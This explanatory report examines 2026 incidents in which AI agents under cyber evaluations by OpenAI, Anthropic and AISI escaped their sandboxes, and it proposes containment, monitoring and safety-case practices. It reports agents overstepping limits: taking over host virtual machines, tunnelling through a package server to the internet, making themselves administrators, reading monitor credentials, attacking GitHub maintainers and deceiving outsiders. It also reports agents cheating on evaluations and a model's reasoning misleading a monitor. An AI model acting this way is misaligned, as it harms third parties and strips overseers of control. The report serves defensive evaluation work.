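Testers often run an agent inside a container, a compartment that gives a program its own files and settings. The containers on one machine share that machine's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel still has to break through the software running the simulation.

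OpenAI gave each run its own container. On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine hosting its container, and later that night a second agent independently did the same. ExploitGym's tasks on the Linux kernel measure much the same skill that an agent needs to break out of a container.

AISI had been studying this problem before the summer. In March it released SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. In April it reported that a sandbox on its own research platform had leaked information to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running inside it. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Such information helps an agent look for a way out.

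The agents in AISI's July test ran in virtual machines, and none tried to break out. They did not need to, because AISI had given them an open internet connection. The virtual machines protected AISI's own systems but not the software maintainers on GitHub.

### Why "no direct internet access" was not enough

The second OpenAI agent to take over its virtual machine then tried to go online, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent got around the controls by exploiting the package server.

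An agent without direct internet access may still be able to reach outside addresses through another machine, so containment depends on how strictly that machine checks requests. OpenAI meant its package server to pass on only requests for software, but flaws in the server let agents send other requests through it. Some workloads also had a web cache, which fetched internet content under central rules whose strictness varied between workloads. Every service of this kind has to work almost perfectly for the sandbox to contain the agent.

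Agents reached the internet through the package server on 8 July, the day before the first takeover of a virtual machine, so stronger virtual machines would not have kept them offline.

The simplest fix is to disconnect the package server as well. Before the run begins, testers can copy the software they expect an agent to need onto a server with no outside connection. This limits the agent to tools that someone thought of in advance, which is a real drawback in a test meant to measure its maximum ability. But an agent that takes over the server gains only the software stored there.

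A sandbox also needs two independent network controls. One can run on the computer that hosts the agent and allow connections only to the listed targets. The other can run on separate equipment at the edge of the test network and block all traffic to the outside. Each then compensates for a mistake in the other, provided they run different software and have different administrator logins. But if both make an exception for the same package server, neither will stop traffic that passes through it.

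### Links between runs, and control of the boundary

OpenAI's agents built their message board with a login that many workloads shared. To prevent this, testers can give each run its own login and its own copy of any service it needs, then delete both when the run ends.

Isolation between runs matters more as their number grows. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. On average, one will get out if the agents can't communicate, but all 1,000 can if that agent posts its method where the others will find it. Agents that share the open internet always have somewhere to leave messages, so private logins would not have been enough in AISI's test, where agents left theirs on GitHub.

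An agent should also be unable to change its own limits. OpenAI tried to ensure this by controlling each container's network boundary separately from the container. But the package server had in practice become part of the boundary, and agents made themselves administrators of it. The settings that define a boundary should be kept on systems that no login inside the test can access. So should the credentials for monitoring tools, which OpenAI's agents read on 19 July.

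Anthropic ran its evaluations on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. OpenAI's agents shared a research network with other work, so a failed test could damage that work too. Separate infrastructure is a sensible precaution for any company that tests a model's ability to attack networks, though the Claude incidents showed that it doesn't protect outsiders.

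### Why the layers must fail separately

Several layers are much safer than one only if they don't fail for the same reason. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a sandbox has three layers and each fails in 1 test out of 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one test in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that in 1 test out of 500, a single fault defeats all three layers at once, such as a flaw in a server that every layer trusts. Each layer still fails in about 1 test out of 100, so an engineer who checked them one at a time would notice no difference. But the agent now gets out in about 1 test out of 500, which is 2,000 times as often as if the layers failed independently. Adding a fourth layer that trusts the same server would not help.

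Dung and Mai argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that every method of making AI systems safe has conditions under which it may fail, so the value of combining several depends on how far they share those conditions. In Mythos 5's package attack, for example, the model's belief that the internet was simulated weakened its own restraint. The same belief, written out in its reasoning, misled a monitor that Anthropic later tested on the record of the attack, so two seemingly different protections had the same weakness. A closed network connection would have worked regardless of what the model believed.

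The agent's ability can also make several barriers fail together. Every software barrier is weaker against a model that is better at finding software flaws, and after getting through one barrier the model will try the next. This is a good reason to include at least one layer that doesn't rely on complicated software being free of flaws, such as a test network with no physical link to the internet.

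### Checking the environment

Anthropic says that careful validation of "all internet access paths" before its evaluations could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. Claude Opus 4.7 had a direct connection, which a tester could have found by trying to open a public website from the agent's machine. The early Claude Opus 4.6 and the internal research model went online through other machines in the exercise, so checking only their starting machine might have found nothing wrong.

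Testers have to try to get out of the test environment from every machine the agent might take over, using the administrator rights it might gain, and repeat the check whenever the environment changes. One path out at Irregular was open for about five months.

Models can help check for misconfigurations. AISI published a case study on 7 July in which its engineers used frontier models to look for them in its research platform. Three weeks later, it discovered that agents had been attacking outsiders over a connection it had opened on purpose. A search for misconfigurations might not flag that connection, because AISI had intended it to be open.

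### Tasks, scope and a way to give up

Agents often left the exercise after failing to find a permitted solution, so testers should confirm that one exists. For an ordinary capture-the-flag task, they can script a known solution and run it before each batch of tests. If the script doesn't retrieve the flag, something is broken. The script should also run during long tests, because a target can shut down partway through, as the research model's did. AISI is adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and that an agent can solve them by the intended route.

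The instructions also have to be true. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but nobody had verified this. A tester can avoid this problem by writing a rule instead of a description. The rule "Do not use the internet, and stop and report it if you find that you can" applies whether or not the model has access.

A good scope statement also lists the machines the agent may attack and rules out everything else, however real or unreal it looks. The agent then doesn't have to work out whether a company exists before leaving it alone. If the test includes internet access, the statement should also specify what the agent may use the internet for and forbid it to deceive people. AISI's July instructions left out both. Clear rules would probably prevent some incidents, but they can't replace containment, because GPT-6 Astra sometimes broke such a rule in AISI's simulations.

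The agent also needs an acceptable way to stop. Testers should try the quit command before the run, because Opus 4.6 used one eight times and it did nothing. They should also record giving up separately from failing, and tell the agent that they will.

The drawback is that some models will give up on tasks they could have solved and so look less capable than they are. Testers can correct much of this by checking each claim that a task is impossible and rerunning the task if the claim is wrong.

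### When somebody else runs the test

A developer that hires an outside evaluator can easily assume that the evaluator has checked the environment, while the evaluator assumes that the developer knows how it works. Anthropic and Irregular had a misunderstanding of this kind. The evaluator should document and test every connection, because it built the environment. The developer should then repeat the most important checks, because it knows the model better and because different people are more likely to catch a mistake. Each side also needs a named person who can stop the test without waiting for the other side.

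SC Media also proposes that if an evaluator discovers three months after a test that it had configured the test wrongly, it should be able to tell each customer whether that customer's runs were affected. This requires a record of which version ran, with what settings, who approved it and what changed later. Software companies commonly keep such records for their live systems.

The Claude incidents suggest that such records would be worth the effort. Anthropic's first search of its runs missed the January case. With a complete record of the settings, the company could have started from a list of the runs that used the faulty environment. Irregular also provided similar environments to several developers, so one error could affect customers who had no contact with each other. Since the incidents, Irregular has described further work on documenting setups, sharing forensic evidence and revalidating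 its environments.

A contract also has to allow time for all this. Irregular usually gets only a few days before a release, and a developer that sets such a short deadline limits how carefully anyone can check the sandbox.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI changed

The three organisations have changed different things, mostly in line with what went wrong in their own tests.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
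|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Plans tighter network and access controls, confined execution and regular automated security testing | Promised to secure the whole evaluation process, including links with partners | Tightened internet controls; staff must justify any access |
| Monitoring | Extended chain-of-thought monitoring; staff can stop experiments at any hour | Built a monitor that blocks escape attempts and ends the task; asks outside testers to run one | Introduced real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions |
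| Test design | Trains models to report broken tasks | Added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution | Checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable |
| Outside help | CrowdStrike and other advisers | Planned a review by METR; closer checks on evaluators | National Cyber Security Centre |

OpenAI's plan focuses most on infrastructure, which makes sense because its agents broke through that infrastructure. Anthropic has put more effort into monitoring and the models' own conduct. This would help in environments Anthropic doesn't control, but it depends heavily on the company's evaluators. An outside tester that runs Anthropic's recommended monitor in a badly built sandbox is more likely to notice an escape, but the agent may already have reached a third party by then.

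AISI is the only one of the three whose main fault was a deliberate choice, and it has changed how it makes that choice. By 1 October it had made all three changes it had promised, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency.

### Should the agent have internet access?

AISI had opened its test to the internet to give agents the tools an attacker would have. Human hackers look up documentation, download software and search for leaked passwords, and a model that can't do these things during a test may look less dangerous than it is. If a developer releases it with weak safeguards as a result, the release could harm far more people than a test. On this view, a small risk to outsiders during a test is worth taking to avoid a larger one later.

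But the outsiders in AISI's test didn't know about that risk and hadn't agreed to it. The decision also seems to have been inconsistent with AISI's practice elsewhere. In August the institute said it already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except its cyber ranges, where agents were trying to break into systems.

Testers can limit an agent's internet access without cutting it off entirely. They could allow only a list of approved websites, although most useful lists would include GitHub, where the agent in AISI's test did the most harm. A better rule would restrict what the agent can do on a site, letting it read pages and download files but not register accounts, post messages or upload anything. However, software has to enforce such a rule, and it could fail as OpenAI's package server did, which was supposed to pass on only harmless requests. A person could instead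 fetch the tools that an agent asks for. This would be slower, but a delay of a few minutes for each tool might be tolerable in a 30-hour test.

The more a capable model needs the internet, the less accurate an offline test would be. A test that AISI ran in November gives some evidence of how much such a model needs it.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. The work took five months. The network has three separate systems of Windows accounts and computers, one each for corporate work, management and research. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated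 protection on individual machines.

AISI planted a way into its earlier ranges, but not into Zero Energy. The agent starts on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with many security tools, and has no login for the company's network. AISI told the agent to recover the stored, scrambled form of the research system's main administrator password and gave it no hints.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
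|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

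Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that it performed all the evaluations "with the internet off". AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards but separately monitored their actions to keep them within the limits of the test, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. Both precautions were missing in July, when agents with reduced safeguards had a way onto the internet and no purpose-built monitor.

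These results weaken the claim that agents need internet access to show what they can do. The Astra models built or repaired their own tools instead of downloading them. They also formed hypotheses about the defences and designed experiments to test them, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

AISI didn't run the same test with internet access, so the effect of a connection is unknown. It describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A lower limit may be enough for the Astra models, because OpenAI already classes both as Critical for hacking and a higher score would hardly change what safeguards they need.

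A high score on an offline test is good evidence that a model is dangerous, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it isn't. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, but it might have done better if it could have looked up documentation or downloaded software. The case for allowing internet access is therefore strongest for models that fail without it. Those models are also likely to be less capable, which makes the risk somewhat easier to accept, though Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack.

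### What the simulated network left out

Zero Energy had no security team, human or AI. It was small and had no real users or cloud services, which most organisations rely on to manage logins. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials, because it didn't work well inside the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September onwards. The goal was also narrow. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautions that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. They also don't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

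Some of the omissions probably made the task harder. Real networks are full of old equipment and careless users, and Zero Energy had neither. Haigh thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without help.

A misconfigured router in the range also made the task easier by letting agents make their connections look as though they came from inside the network. Agents could therefore reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI now describes the starting position as "assumed compromise", meaning the attacker already has a foothold. It plans to correct the fault and to test agents from both outside and inside the network.

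Because of the fault, the results provide little evidence about whether the models could have got in from outside. The models still had no passwords and had to defeat the internal defences. All of Sol's attempts failed, so the fault can't have made the task trivial.

The router error also matters for containment. AISI and an experienced security firm had spent five months on this network, yet Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI's own review missed the error. The error distorted a measurement but did no damage outside the exercise, because it affected an internal boundary and the internet was off. A similar error at the outer edge of a test with only one network control could have let an agent out.

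Diario TI also reports second-hand that the NCSC's reviewers had looked for a complete route to the goal and found none. The models found one in every completed run, perhaps with help from the router. If expert reviewers can miss a route into a network, they can presumably also miss a route out of a sandbox.

Zero Energy is also a partial exception to the advice about solvable tasks. AISI had planted no solution, so it couldn't confirm before the first run that one existed. Researchers testing whether a model can do something new will often be in this position. They need tighter containment when a task might be impossible, because stuck agents are the most likely to look for other routes.

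### A written argument that the test is safe

Requiring a safety case is one way to make testers think through all this in advance. AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment setting. Operators of nuclear plants and other dangerous facilities have long written similar documents. For a hacking test, the central claim would be that the agent can't cause serious harm outside the exercise. Supporting claims, each with evidence and a list of assumptions, would cover the network, the credentials, the monitor and the people on call.

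A developer of a weak model can argue that the model can't do harm. AISI published a template in 2024 for arguing that a system has no offensive hacking capabilities. A developer can't make that argument before a test meant to measure those capabilities. The developer can estimate them from earlier models, but AISI's wrong prediction about Zero Energy shows how far off an informed estimate can be.

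The developer's argument would be weak if it relied only on the model being well behaved, because several models attacked in AISI's replays even though they answered correctly that the attack would do harm. An argument based on monitoring holds only for a limited time. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, so a monitor that worked on the last model may miss more of what the next one does. The developer therefore has to base most of the argument on containment, with monitoring and good behaviour as further protection.

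A safety case would probably have helped in 2026. OpenAI would have had to explain, before restarting on 7 July, why agents couldn't exploit its rebuilt package server. They had exploited the old one to reach the internet in May and to gain administrator rights in June, and the company would probably have struggled to produce convincing evidence in two days. Anthropic and Irregular would have needed evidence for the statement that their models were offline, and looking for it would probably have uncovered the internet connection.

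AISI would have had to argue that agents with open internet access would leave outsiders alone. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action in its own test, it had reported in a post that it found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but a reviewer who had read that post would have had good reason to ask what else the agents might do to win.

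The main objection to safety cases is that they can become a formality. The people who write them want the test to go ahead, and they may copy most of the text from the previous safety case. A safety case can also repeat a false assumption that everyone shares. If Anthropic had written down that its models had no internet access, the document would have looked fine. A safety case is useful only if it has to include the results of checks, such as attempts to connect to the internet from each machine.

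Writing a case also delays testing, and evaluators already have little time before a release. Testers could reduce the delay by writing one case for each environment and reviewing only what has changed, such as a new model or a longer run. A new model shouldn't count as a minor change, even if the sandbox is the same.

### Who should review it

The reviewer should be someone who doesn't need the results and can refuse permission. For routine tests, a security team elsewhere in the same company might be enough. For a model that might reach the Critical level, an outside reviewer seems justified, because a failure would mostly harm people outside the company, who have no say in the decision.

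AISI is an obvious candidate for reviewer, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it depends on companies' goodwill. It could advise a company to wait, but a company that disliked the advice could stop asking. AISI also runs dangerous tests of its own, which somebody else would have to approve. The NCSC has relevant expertise and has already helped with AISI's repairs, though both are part of the British government.

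Outside review also gives more people detailed knowledge of a powerful model and the defences around it. The defence think tank RUSI (2026) has published a report on how to give outside evaluators secure access to frontier models. Secure access is related to containment but different, since a well-protected login doesn't stop the model from leaving the evaluator's sandbox. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers expects them to give outside evaluators appropriate access but doesn't spell out what that means in practice.

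AISI offers more direct guidance, including a toolkit for sandboxing agents and guidelines that recommend fitting the sandbox to the particular evaluation. On 12 October it also set out the technical practices it thinks AI developers most urgently need. But AISI already had its sandboxing guidelines in July, and its own test still went wrong. A standard would do more good if somebody had to show that a test met it before the agents started.
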